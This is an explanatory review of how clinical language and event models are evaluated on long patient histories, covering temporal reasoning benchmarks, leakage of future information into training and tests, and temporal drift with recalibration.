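| Ordering events | Did her heart attack come before her diabetes diagnosis? | Yes, by about six weeks |
| Computing an interval | How long after the diabetes diagnosis did she enter hospital with heart failure? | Four days short of four years |
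| Telling current from outdated facts | In March 2025, had she had a heart attack in the past three years? | No, the sentence that suggests one dates from 2021 |
| Following a trend | How has her HbA1c changed since March 2019? | It fell from 7.9% to 6.8%, then rose to 8.4% |
| Declining to answer | What was her eGFR in 2020? | The record doesn't say |

A simple text search could answer the first question. Describing the trend requires all three HbA1c results, because a model that used only the first and last would report a small rise and miss the fall in between. The last question is harder than it looks because the record contains an eGFR from December 2021, which a model can easily give by mistake.

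In *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) scored several of these skills separately. They used a language model to turn the coded data of 385 MIMIC-IV patients into doctor-patient conversations, and a program to work out the correct answers from the coded data. The table shows the percentage of questions Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly.

| Task | No record | Last visit only | Whole history | 500-token summary |
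|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a laboratory value on a date | 0 | 12 | 84 | 36 |
| Recall a treatment | 20 | 37 | 95 | 45 |
| Classify a trend over two to five visits | 30 | 35 | 47 | 34 |
| Say how a test result changed after a treatment | 26 | 23 | 47 | 22 |
| Decline an unanswerable question | 20 | 93 | 75 | 74 |

With the whole history, the model found single facts fairly reliably but classified only 47% of the trends correctly. It classified 30% correctly with no record, so the history added only 17 percentage points.

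The last row needs careful reading because a program that declined every question would score 100%. Still, giving the model more history made it less likely to decline the questions it should have declined. Some of the answers counted as failures were refusals that the scoring program didn't recognise. Just over half of the real errors were invented values.

### TIMER and where in the record the questions fall

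Doctors who write test questions tend to ask about recent events. Cui, Unell and colleagues (2025), in *TIMER*, measured this in MedAlign, an earlier benchmark written by clinicians. They gave each piece of evidence a position between 0 and 1:

position = (date of evidence − first date) ÷ (last date − first date)

For example, Joan's 2021 kidney test has a position of 0.46. In MedAlign, 55% of the questions concerned the last quarter of the patient's timeline, and 30% concerned the last 5%. A model could therefore score well without using most of the record.

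Cui and colleagues used a language model to generate their own questions. The model received a patient's record with the visits in chronological order and wrote a question, an answer and the dates of the visits that supported the answer. The researchers kept only questions with evidence from more than one date. The records came from an American academic medical centre and covered three and a half years on average. Three clinicians reviewed 100 of the questions and gave them average scores of 98 out of 100 for accuracy, 95 for clinical relevance and 80 for the complexity of the temporal reasoning.

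The model-written questions had their own bias toward the start and end of the record. The researchers therefore made two versions of the benchmark, one that kept this bias and one with questions spread evenly over the timeline.

They also used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 5,000 questions and answers about other patients, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. Three training sets of equal size differed only in which parts of the patients' histories the questions covered. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o mini judged correct.

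| Position of training questions | MedAlign | TIMER, clustered | TIMER, evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.5 | 58.0 | – |
| Mostly recent | 55.5 | 63.9 | 63.7 |
| Mostly start and end | 53.5 | 64.7 | 61.7 |
| Evenly spread | 50.8 | 65.2 | 64.5 |

All three training sets helped, by 4 to 9 points. There is only weak evidence for Cui and colleagues' conclusion that evenly spread questions make a model more robust. The evenly spread benchmark has 248 questions, so the difference between 64.5% and 63.7% is two questions. The difference was somewhat clearer in direct comparisons, where the judge preferred the evenly trained model's answer 51% of the time and the recency-trained model's 45%. The paper's headline gains of 7.3 points on MedAlign and 9.2 on TIMER, which average correctness and completeness, come from the training set clustered at the start and end.

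The training fixed some errors with dates. When asked about a patient's weight over the past year, the original model described a rise from 61.9 to 68 kg that had happened in 2021. The trained model correctly reported a fall to 64 kg by January 2023. But Qwen2.5 7B, which was better to begin with, gained only about 2 points in correctness on each benchmark. Training Llama on short medical questions helped much less, but no comparison model was trained on questions about the same long records without date evidence, so it is unclear how much the dates mattered.

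### MedLoCoMo

*MedLoCoMo* (2026) tests much longer histories. It covers 100 MIMIC-IV patients with an average of 30 hospital admissions. A language model, Qwen3-235B, turned the notes and codes from each admission into a conversation between doctor and patient. A patient's combined conversations average about 74,500 tokens, and the longest combined history has 156,500.

The same model then wrote 17,892 questions with answers of at most ten words. Half concern one admission, and the rest concern several. A third of all the questions have no answer in the record. The model made these by slightly changing answerable questions, so they look reasonable. For Joan, an example would be "Why did the doctors stop metformin during the 2023 admission?" when her record doesn't show that they did.

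Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers to answerable questions, and a program checked whether each tested model declined to answer the unanswerable ones. The table shows the percentage correct for six of the 13 models.

| Model | One admission | Several admissions | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 88.4 | 39.9 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 80.8 | 31.3 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 72.1 | 44.6 | 38.8 |
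| Gemma 3 27B | 44.0 | 23.8 | 53.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 37.2 | 12.9 | 64.6 |
| Lingshu 32B | 27.5 | 22.0 | 0.0 |

Every model did worse when the evidence came from several admissions. GPT-5.1 got 45% of questions about the course of a disease right, 36% of comparisons between admissions, and 34% of questions about how often something happened. MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 with medical training, answered fewer questions correctly than the original.

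The larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one on questions about several admissions, but was far better at declining questions that had no answer. It may also have declined many questions that did have an answer, which the judge would have marked as wrong. *MedLoCoMo* also reports a combined score that counts correct answers and correct refusals, but a program that declined every question would score 33%, higher than six of the 13 models.

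### Does accuracy fall as the record gets longer?

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) used real records instead of synthetic conversations. The 183 patients had been screened or treated for breast cancer, and half of the records covered 14 years or more. A cancer specialist answered up to 21 questions about each patient, such as the year of the first diagnosis, which gave 1,664 answers for the test. The researchers divided the records into four groups by length.

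| Model | Shortest quarter (%) | Longest quarter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.4 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 96.3 | 94.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 61.3 | 40.6 |
| Llama-Poro-2 70B | 92.6 | 6.2 |

The last model, which specialises in Finnish, has a context window of 8,192 tokens, too small for many of the longer records. For the better models, accuracy fell by only two or three points.

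Even that small fall may have little to do with record length. Saukkoriipi and colleagues point out that the longest and shortest records belong to different patients and come with a different mix of questions. Someone with a long record is more likely to have had a second cancer or several rounds of treatment, which makes the questions harder regardless of the number of tokens.

The study's design also contributed to the high scores. The longest record had fewer than 27,000 tokens, and the hospital authority had already removed material unrelated to breast cancer. The prompts listed the permitted answers. The specialist labelled the records twice, two months apart, and the researchers dropped the 13% of answers that had changed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

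Most of the questions asked for a single fact. One asked whether the patient had received treatment such as chemotherapy before surgery, which requires comparing dates. Accuracy on that question averaged 63%, the lowest of any question, and ranged from 5% to 99% across systems.

*ObGynLongBench* comes closer to isolating the effect of the record because it gives the model the same question with different amounts of history. Its 1,500 multiple-choice questions cover 976 real pregnancies at a Chinese hospital. Each question concerns a decision at a particular visit, and the history stops there so that later entries can't reveal the answer. The model receives the relevant evidence alone, all the records from the day of the visit, or the full history, which averages about 31,000 tokens.

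| Model | Evidence only (%) | Same day (%) | Full history (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1 | 67.1 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.8 | 61.2 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.4 | 62.3 | 64.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.5 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 64.0 | 48.1 | 41.3 |

All 17 models scored 8 to 23 points lower with the full history than with only the evidence. This is good evidence that models have trouble using a long record, though not all of the loss comes from failing to find facts, because giving a model the evidence also shows it which facts matter. Gemini 3 Flash still got 21% of the questions wrong with only the evidence, compared with 31% with the full history, so many of its mistakes probably come from applying the medical rule incorrectly.

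When the researchers grouped the questions by length of history, accuracy fell steadily from the shortest group to the longest, and the models' use of evidence fell too. To measure use of evidence, the researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Flash compare each model's explanation with the evidence supporting the right answer and score it from 0 to 5. Three other judges gave similar scores on a sample of 100 cases.

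On average, the models scored 5.4 points lower on a patient's later questions than on her first. Like the Finnish result, this comparison can't separate the effect of a longer history from that of harder questions. The history gets longer as a pregnancy advances, and decisions late in pregnancy may also be harder. The comparison between evidence and full history avoids this problem because the question stays the same.

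Errors also tended to cluster in the same patients. Among women with two questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 61% of the second questions right if it had answered the first correctly, and 49% if it had not. For Gemini 3 Flash, the difference was less than one percentage point. A doctor who uses a model repeatedly on one patient may therefore get wrong answers more or less often than the model's average.

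### Choosing what to put in front of the model

If models use long histories poorly, a shorter input might help. Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, compared five strategies on 1,000 MedLoCoMo questions, 286 of them unanswerable:

- **Full:** the whole history, cut off if it exceeds the context window.
- **Recent:** only the latest admissions.
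- **Passages:** the parts of the original conversations most similar to the question.
- **Facts:** short statements that a language model extracted from each admission beforehand, again chosen by similarity to the question.
- **Both:** a mixture of passages and facts.

The last four had a limit of 7,000 tokens, which the researchers estimate is about a fifth of the average history. Of the four small models tested (3 to 9 billion parameters), three were most accurate overall with passages and facts together, and the fourth with passages alone. Akinrele and colleagues conclude that selecting relevant evidence can work better than supplying more history.

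However, two of the four models had context windows of 32,000 tokens, too small for most of the full histories. One of these, Mistral 7B, gave a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions when it received the full history. The fairest comparison uses the other two models, Llama 3.2 3B and GLM-4 9B, which had context windows of 128,000 tokens. The table averages these two models' percentages of correct answers.

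| Question type | Full | Recent | Passages | Facts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for a treatment, one admission | 75 | 54 | 76 | 57 | 80 |
| Medical reasoning, one admission | 65 | 39 | 71 | 53 | 71 |
| Course of a disease, several admissions | 49 | 34 | 47 | 39 | 47 |
| Comparison of admissions | 56 | 39 | 55 | 39 | 54 |
| Frequency of an event, several admissions | 44 | 34 | 42 | 35 | 47 |
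| Unanswerable, one admission | 18 | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 |
| Unanswerable, several admissions | 7 | 29 | 29 | 26 | 30 |

For these two models, retrieving passages helped with questions about one admission, where the answer is usually in one place. It made almost no difference to answerable questions about several admissions. It helped most clearly with unanswerable questions about several admissions, which the models hardly ever declined to answer when they had the full history. The models did much worse with extracted facts alone than with the original passages on every type of answerable question.

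Other benchmarks gave similar results. In Wang and colleagues' tests, all four models were most accurate when given the full history, and giving them five retrieved complete visits instead lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Summaries and stores of extracted facts did far worse, partly because they dropped the connections between facts. The researchers inserted 19 sentences in which a doctor linked a finding to a diagnosis, then built the summaries and fact stores. At most one of the 19 links could be recovered afterwards. For Joan, such a summary might keep the low eGFR and the diabetes but lose a doctor's remark that the diabetes caused the low eGFR.

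On *ObGynLongBench*, a single round of retrieval gave 58.9% accuracy and used about a seventh of the tokens needed to read the full history, which gave 59.6%. Summarising the record week by week gave 57.9%. An agent, a model that can search the record several times before answering, reached 64.2%. It gained most on questions that depended on older records, but used slightly more tokens than reading the full history.

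Agents may also have an advantage on intervals and trends because they can calculate the answer with a database query. *ESL-Bench* (2026) tested this on 100 simulated people, each with one to five years of medical exams, life events and daily device readings. Agents with database access scored 48–58%, while systems that retrieved stored text scored 30–38%. The gap was widest for comparisons and explanations.

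### Model-written questions and model judges

Some of MedLoCoMo's questions can apparently be answered without the relevant part of the record. In Akinrele and colleagues' study, the "recent" strategy left out about four-fifths of the average history, yet the four models correctly answered 44% of the answerable questions while citing only 11% of the admissions that contained the evidence. Mistral correctly answered 67% of the questions about reasons for a treatment, although each depended on a single admission that was usually missing from its input.

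In one of the paper's own examples, the question is why doctors withheld Coumadin, a blood thinner, after a procedure. The answer is the risk of bleeding, which any model with basic medical knowledge could guess. Chronic problems also come up again in later admissions, so recent text can contain the answer to a question about an earlier admission. MedLoCoMo would be easier to interpret if it included a test with no record, like the one Wang and colleagues ran.

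The choice of judge also seems to matter a great deal. In Akinrele and colleagues' study, where the judge was Gemma 4 26B, Llama 3.2 3B got 54% of the comparisons between admissions right with the full history. In the original paper, where the judge was Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 got 36% on the same type of question. A model with 3 billion parameters is very unlikely to be better at this than GPT-5.1. The sample of 143 questions is too small to give a precise figure, but chance alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 18 points. The judges probably applied different standards, although differences in the prompts could also contribute.

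Akinrele and colleagues also used a second judge, MedGemma 27B, which agreed with the first on 79% of answers. No clinician checked either judge. The MedLoCoMo team reports that its judge agreed with human reviewers, but that judge is given only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. If the record supports two reasonable answers, it can mark the one that differs from the reference wrong. This is more likely for a question about a pattern over ten admissions than for one about a single test result. Questions about several admissions were harder under both of Akinrele and colleagues' judges, so that finding is more reliable than any particular score.

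Checks on the questions themselves were more reassuring. For *ObGynLongBench*, three junior doctors reviewed 100 questions and, by majority, judged 96 answers correct, one incorrect and three uncertain. *MedLoCoMo* reports finding no errors in a check of about 300 questions, but lists further checks by clinicians as future work.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic conversations may not reproduce the ambiguity, repetition, conflicting dates and missing information of real clinical text. The conversations may therefore fail to test problems like the vague date of Joan's heart attack, which was copied forward for years. MedLoCoMo also avoids fine comparisons of time within a hospital stay, because many events in the source data have a date but no hour.

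Outdated facts also get little attention. Some new facts in a record add to earlier ones, while others replace them. Joan's 2019 diabetes diagnosis still holds after her 2023 heart failure diagnosis, but a new prescription might replace her metformin. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that this distinction remains untested even after TIMER. *MedCache* (2026) begins to address this gap with LEMMA-Bench, which tests whether an AI system tracks which facts are still valid and scores this separately from its reasoning.

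None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026. The most capable general models with reported scores were GPT-5.1 on MedLoCoMo and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ClinTraceBench. *ObGynLongBench* tested only the smaller, faster versions of commercial models and used GPT-5.5 only to check its judge. Current models would probably score higher, but it is unclear which weaknesses would remain. A larger model is not always better at these tasks. On ClinTraceBench, the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 70.6% of all questions correctly with the full history, and Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.8% correctly.

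## When information from the future leaks into training and tests

Researchers test nearly all of these models on old records, in which the outcome is already known. For the test to be fair, the model must receive only information that a doctor could have seen at the time of the prediction. If it receives later information, the test has leakage, and the model usually looks more accurate than it would be in a hospital.

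### Event time and availability time

Much of this leakage comes from treating an entry's event time, when something happened to the patient, as its availability time. For Joan's heart failure code, the event time is 14 March 2023 and the availability time is 27 March. If researchers select entries by event time and ask a model to predict on 15 March whether she will die in hospital, the model receives the code 12 days early. Even if they wait until she goes home on 19 March to predict readmission, the model still uses a code that won't exist for another eight days.

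Blood tests usually have a shorter delay. *EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that converts hospital records into dated events, and gives an example from MIMIC-IV. Staff took a patient's blood for thyroid and vitamin B12 tests 40.1 hours after admission, and the results became available at 48.1 hours. A model making a prediction at 44.1 hours should not receive those results. In another patient's record, the result from a lung fluid sample became available 61 days after collection.

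EHR2Trace stores both times for each event e. It includes the event in a prediction at time τ only if

event time(e) ≤ τ and availability time(e) ≤ τ

In a public sample of 100 MIMIC-IV patients, 71% of timed events had an availability time later than their event time. Two published conversions of the same sample to the standard formats OMOP and MEDS did not keep a separate availability time. Some developers deliberately use the event time, as Epic did when it placed laboratory results for Curiosity at the time of collection.

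The availability rule helps only if the hospital recorded when information became available. When that time is missing, EHR2Trace uses the event time and marks it as an assumption. It did this for 11% of timed events in the full MIMIC-IV data, 51% in a dataset from Johns Hopkins and 99.8% in one from the University of Colorado, where the rule would therefore remove almost nothing.

### What backdated diagnoses do to a model

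Yang, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of timing errors on 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients who spent at least 72 hours in hospital. The model, a logistic regression, received counts of the codes in each patient's history and predicted death by the day after discharge, which happened to 3.2% of patients. The researchers trained a separate version under each of three rules:

- **Availability:** include a timed event only if both its times are at or before the prediction.
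- **Event time only:** ignore the availability time.
- **Backdating:** place all diagnoses from the current admission at the moment of admission.

They then tested the models on histories prepared under the same rule and different ones. The table shows the results for predictions six hours after admission. The last column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing would score about 0.03.

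| Training histories | Test histories | AUROC | Precision-recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Availability | 0.829 | 0.222 |
| Backdated | Backdated | 0.965 | 0.654 |
| Backdated | Availability | 0.642 | 0.071 |

Backdating raised the AUROC by 0.136 (95% interval 0.116 to 0.157). But when the backdated model received only the information available at six hours, its AUROC fell to 0.642, compared with 0.829 for the model trained on only that information. Leakage therefore inflated the test result and made the model worse in practice. The model probably learned to rely on codes such as cardiac arrest, so it had less need to learn from early warning signs. Those codes are missing for every patient at the bedside, so the model loses most of its ability to tell patients apart.

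The problem remained when the prediction came later in the stay. At 48 hours, the backdated model scored 0.963 on backdated histories and 0.694 on properly filtered ones, compared with 0.863 for the model trained with the availability rule.

Ignoring availability times made much less difference. When both models received properly filtered histories, the one trained on event times alone stayed within 0.012 AUROC of the availability model. For this task, including a blood result a few hours early mattered far less than including a diagnosis from the end of the stay. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested only logistic regression and one measure of death, so these effects could differ in size for a transformer or another outcome.

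### Diagnosis codes in published studies

Many published prediction studies use information that would not be available when the prediction is made. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, starting with those most cited per year. In 92 of them, the outcome occurred during the same admission as the prediction. Of these, 37 (40.2%) used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs, although coders finalise the codes only after discharge and the documentation for both databases warns against this use.

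Ramadan and colleagues trained three simple models on the codes alone to test how well they predict death in hospital. The models achieved AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976, higher than ETHOS and other published models that also had many other inputs. Cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the codes most strongly linked to death. One of the models also gave considerable weight to a superficial injury of the cornea. The researchers suggest that doctors may have time to document such minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code could be a sign of survival.

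The review counts the studies that used the codes but doesn't measure how much the codes inflated each result. Some codes would also have been safe to use. For example, Joan's diabetes was known long before her 2023 admission, so a model could have taken it from her earlier visits. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* notes that coders sometimes, though rarely, enter diagnoses during a stay.

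Hospitals also flag which diagnoses were present on admission, but these flags don't prevent the leak. Coders add them after assigning the codes, so the flags, like the codes, are not available when the prediction is made. Testing on later calendar years does not expose the leak, because the later records contain the same kind of codes.

The problem is probably smaller for forecasts over several years, because most diagnoses in a long history come from visits that ended long before the prediction. It still affects the most recent admission, which is often the most informative.

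### Plans and suspicions in the record

Notes can reveal an outcome before anyone codes it. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, tried to predict which patients would go home the day after planned spine surgery. For patients who did, they used only notes from the day of the operation, but some of those notes still mentioned the expected discharge, with phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow".

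In one study, researchers identified the words that most influenced a BERT model, masked those related to discharge and retrained it. Its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.85 and it identified 57% of next-day discharges instead of 68%, but its Brier score improved from 0.09 to 0.07.

Masking removes only part of the information. In an example from a follow-up paper, *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026), the program masks only "tomorrow" in "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled". The remaining words still suggest that the patient will leave soon.

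The choice of notes may have been another source of leakage. According to both papers, patients with longer stays could have notes from any day up to two days before discharge. A note from the third day after surgery would show that the patient had not gone home on the first day, and masking words about discharge would not remove that clue.

If a doctor writes "home tomorrow" before the model makes its prediction, using the note isn't strictly leakage, but the prediction just tells the doctor something she already knows. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that researchers should treat this as a separate problem. Suppose Joan's doctor suspects heart failure and orders a heart scan. A model that raises its estimate of Joan's risk because of the order may be right, but its accuracy doesn't show that it could have warned the doctor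 before she suspected heart failure herself. The lactate order that raised the predicted risk in ARES is a real example.

Such signals can be very informative. Yang, Jiao and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models received only administrative data and records of staff activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. These models came close to the published results of models that had the full record.

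One way to test for this dependence is to count only the predictions made before the first sign that staff suspected the problem. An early version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.62 across all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, across only the predictions made before the first evidence of treatment planning.

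The updated version did much better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 overall across four health systems, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a bacterial culture. Among patients it correctly flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff recognised the sepsis, depending on the site.

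The result also depends on which sign of clinical suspicion researchers use as the cut-off. Under one definition of sepsis in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, stopping at the first lactate order reduced the sepsis model's AUROC to 0.75, but stopping at orders for blood cultures and antibiotics did not reduce it. Neither result measures exactly how much the model depends on clinicians, because the cut-off also changes which patients and predictions remain in the test. Doctors may also become suspicious well before they order anything.

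### Hindsight in tests of general language models

A test can also leak future information by giving a language model the full chart and asking what it would have done earlier. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this leak in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, using 96 cardiology admissions at a Chinese teaching hospital. They divided each admission into decision points and asked five language models for a diagnosis and a plan at each one. In one version of the test, the models received only the evidence available so far, while in the other they received all the test results and other objective findings from the whole stay at every point. Neither version included the doctors' own conclusions.

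| Result | Evidence so far | Complete record |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable final diagnosis | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| At least one unacceptable decision before the final one | 55.3% | 88.7% |
| Earlier decisions that already named the final diagnosis | 87.4% | 90.9% |
| Earlier decisions that were defensible at the time | 69.7% | 41.9% |

With the complete record, the models made many more decisions that the evidence at the time did not support. At admission, for example, Gemma 3 27B ordered fewer immediate tests and more treatments, apparently because the record already included later findings. A benchmark that scored only diagnoses would not have revealed this problem, because the models diagnosed about equally well with both versions, or slightly better with the complete record.

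Another language model made these ratings, and it agreed only modestly with physicians on which decisions were unacceptable, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But Chen and colleagues also checked for leakage without relying on ratings, by giving each piece of evidence a random code. In 52.8% of the earlier decisions, the models cited the code of a result that did not exist yet.

Leakage is harder to prevent when a model searches the database itself. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) describes a benchmark question for which the program selected documents by chart time. The patient's discharge summary had a chart time of midnight, but the hospital stored it at 18:19 that day. The model could therefore read the summary, which named the diagnosis as a flare of Crohn's disease, before it was available. Looking up an admission can also leak later information, because the row with the admission time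 also shows when the patient left and whether they died in hospital.

### Checking for leakage

The most direct protection is to freeze the record at the time of the prediction. Ramadan and colleagues recommend doing this based on when the hospital's system stored each entry. *ClinSeekAgent* also hides discharge and death fields until the patient has left. When Chen and colleagues were unsure when a finding became known, they released it on the latest plausible day, so that a mistake would withhold information rather than leak it.

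Freezing works only if the timestamps are right, so researchers also need to audit them. Ramadan and colleagues advise asking clinicians and data specialists when each kind of input really becomes available, and reporting this in the paper. EHR2Trace automates part of this audit by comparing the converted data with the original records. Its checks caught all 28 errors its developers deliberately introduced, though unanticipated errors may be harder to catch.

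A timestamp audit can miss an input that has no timestamp. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) found such a leak in their earlier model, which predicted death from the first 48 hours of intensive care. One input was the total length of the stay, which isn't known until the stay ends. After they removed it and redesigned parts of the model, its AUROC on MIMIC-IV was 0.878 to 0.900, slightly below that of gradient boosting.

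Retesting a model with stricter time limits on its input shows how much a suspected leak affects its score. *EarlyDx* (2026) tests whether a language model can list a patient's diagnoses at the time emergency staff decide on admission. Selecting records by when they were stored, instead of when the event occurred, removed 19.3% of radiology reports but only 2.7% of laboratory results. The model's F1 score fell from 0.546 to 0.512, still well above the 0.385 of the best model without special training.

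In other cases the correction makes almost no difference. For *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an event model on intensive-care records from Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They placed the diagnoses from each stay at discharge, but about 10% of the notes were timestamped before they were created. When they moved every note to the time staff first filed it, the average AUROC over 44 tasks fell from 0.8444 to 0.8434, about the difference between two training runs of the same model.

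That result applies to a fairly mild leak, because the data included only the type of each note, not its text. Moving the full text of a discharge summary could have a much larger effect. The researchers also ran the check on a simpler comparison model, not on TWICE.

Lyu and colleagues also disclose that, until October 2026, they sometimes included test patients when checking during development how realistic the model's simulated futures were. They say the checks involved no test labels and produced none of the paper's figures, but they kept the affected patients in the final test.

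## How accuracy changes as medicine and coding change over the years

Even a test without leakage measures a model's accuracy only for the years its records cover. Hospitals use the model on later patients, but its parameters stay fixed after training. Temporal drift is change in patients, care or coding over the years that makes the model less accurate.

### Where drift comes from

The mix of patients can change. *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2022) gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the ages of infected people kept shifting. This made it hard to tell how much death rates had really improved. A model trained on one wave could be used on much younger or older patients in the next.

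Outcome rates can change too. In the hospital data used in *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)*, the share of infections that no available antibiotic could treat fell from 75.7% in 2020–2023 to 37.6% in 2024.

New treatments change what doctors do and how patients fare. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites Korean obesity guidelines, which changed as new drugs became available. An event model trained on older records has few examples of patients on those drugs and may not have tokens for the drugs.

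Coding systems also change. When American hospitals moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in 2015, the code for uncomplicated type 2 diabetes changed from 250.00 to E11.9, and a model trained only on the old codes has no learned representation of the new one. For *FoMoH*, a benchmark with records from 1986 to 2023, Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) convert old codes to new ones, choosing the most common match when there are several and dropping codes that have none.

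New record software can be even more disruptive. The hospital behind MIMIC-III switched systems in 2008, which gave every clinical measurement a new variable name. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) found that models using the raw variables did badly after the switch. Grouping the variables by clinical concept limited the drop in AUROC to 0.06 for predicting death and 0.03 for long stays.

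Finally, a prediction can change a patient's care, and therefore the outcome it predicted. Suppose a model gives 100 patients like Joan a 30% risk of a heart failure admission, so the clinic phones them every week. If the calls prevent a third of the admissions, 20 patients go into hospital instead of 30, and the model seems to overestimate risk. A new model trained on these records would learn that such patients have a 20% risk, but the rate would return to 30% if the clinic stopped phoning them.

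### Why ranking can hold while probabilities fail

If better treatment halves every patient's odds of an outcome, predictions made for the old odds will be too high. Odds are p ÷ (1 − p), so a predicted risk of 20% means odds of 0.25. Half of that is 0.125, which is a probability of 0.125 ÷ 1.125, or 11%. Similarly, 50% should become 33%, and 5% should become 2.6%. The old predictions still rank the patients in the same order as the corrected ones, so both sets have the same AUROC.

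*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* evaluates a model that predicts severe tooth loss from American health surveys. The 2016 version's AUROC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850 by 2024. Over the same period, the ratio of actual to predicted cases fell from 1.01 to 0.79, so by 2024 the model predicted about 27% more cases than occurred.

Logistic recalibration corrects the probabilities with two numbers:

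ln(p′ ÷ (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the model's prediction and p′ is the corrected one. Researchers fit the intercept a and the slope b on recent patients whose outcomes they know. A well-calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. If all the odds have halved, b is still 1 and a is ln 0.5, or −0.69. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, a prediction of 80% is corrected to 67% and a prediction of 20% to 33%.

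Poor calibration in later patients can have causes other than drift. In *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, a model had an AUROC of 0.88 in 152 later patients, but a calibration intercept of −1.23 and slope of 0.58. Neither the patients' characteristics nor the outcome rate had changed significantly. The model may have overfitted its training data, which also lowers the slope.

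*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* distinguishes two kinds of drift. In level drift, the overall risk changes but the risk factors keep their relative weights, so the model only needs a new intercept. In structural drift, the weights themselves change and the model needs refitting. In a Polish intensive-care registry covering 2010 to 2020, the adjusted effects of 15 of 37 risk factors differed significantly between earlier and later years. But the model's ranking of patients by risk and its calibration slope stayed reliable in later patients, and mainly the intercept changed. The paper attributes this to many of the changes partly cancelling out.

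Sometimes models also get worse at ranking patients by risk. The model of resistant infections had an AUROC of 0.924 in cross-validation on 2020–2023 data and 0.586 on 2024 data. A lower infection rate alone wouldn't cause such a drop, though the 2024 test had only 60 cases. By contrast, *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* found little decline in Hong Kong. For patients admitted in 2018, a model trained on 2008 data predicted death with an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for one trained on 2017 data.

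### Event models tested on later years

Researchers measure drift by training a model on early years and testing it on later ones. A random split mixes the years, so a model tested on patients from 2020 has already learned from other patients treated in 2020. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023) reports that the usual way of splitting data overestimates performance after deployment. None of the ten paediatric intensive-care studies reviewed in *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* trained on earlier years and tested on later ones. Many public datasets have shifted dates, which also makes testing on later years difficult. MIMIC-IV allows a coarse comparison, and *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) mentions a benchmark that divides it into four periods.

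The main early evidence on event models comes from Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*. They pretrained transformers and recurrent networks to predict the next day's codes, using up to 1.8 million patients and 382 million coded events from early years, such as 2009–2012. They then fitted logistic regressions to predict death in hospital, long stays, readmission and intensive care, using either the models' patient summaries or, for comparison, simple counts of codes.

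On tasks where accuracy visibly declined, AUROC had fallen after five to nine years by an average of 3% with the transformer and 7% with the count-based model. A starting AUROC of 0.80, for example, would fall to 0.776 with the transformer and 0.744 with the count-based model. Pretraining on more patients made the transformer more accurate and more robust.

The event models ranked patients better, but they were not always better calibrated. In an early version of the experiment, the event models were pretrained on only about 29,000 patients, and their probabilities for hospital deaths and readmissions in 2017–2021 were less well calibrated than the count model's. A hospital that acts on a fixed threshold, such as a 20% risk, could therefore do worse with an event model, even if it ranks patients better.

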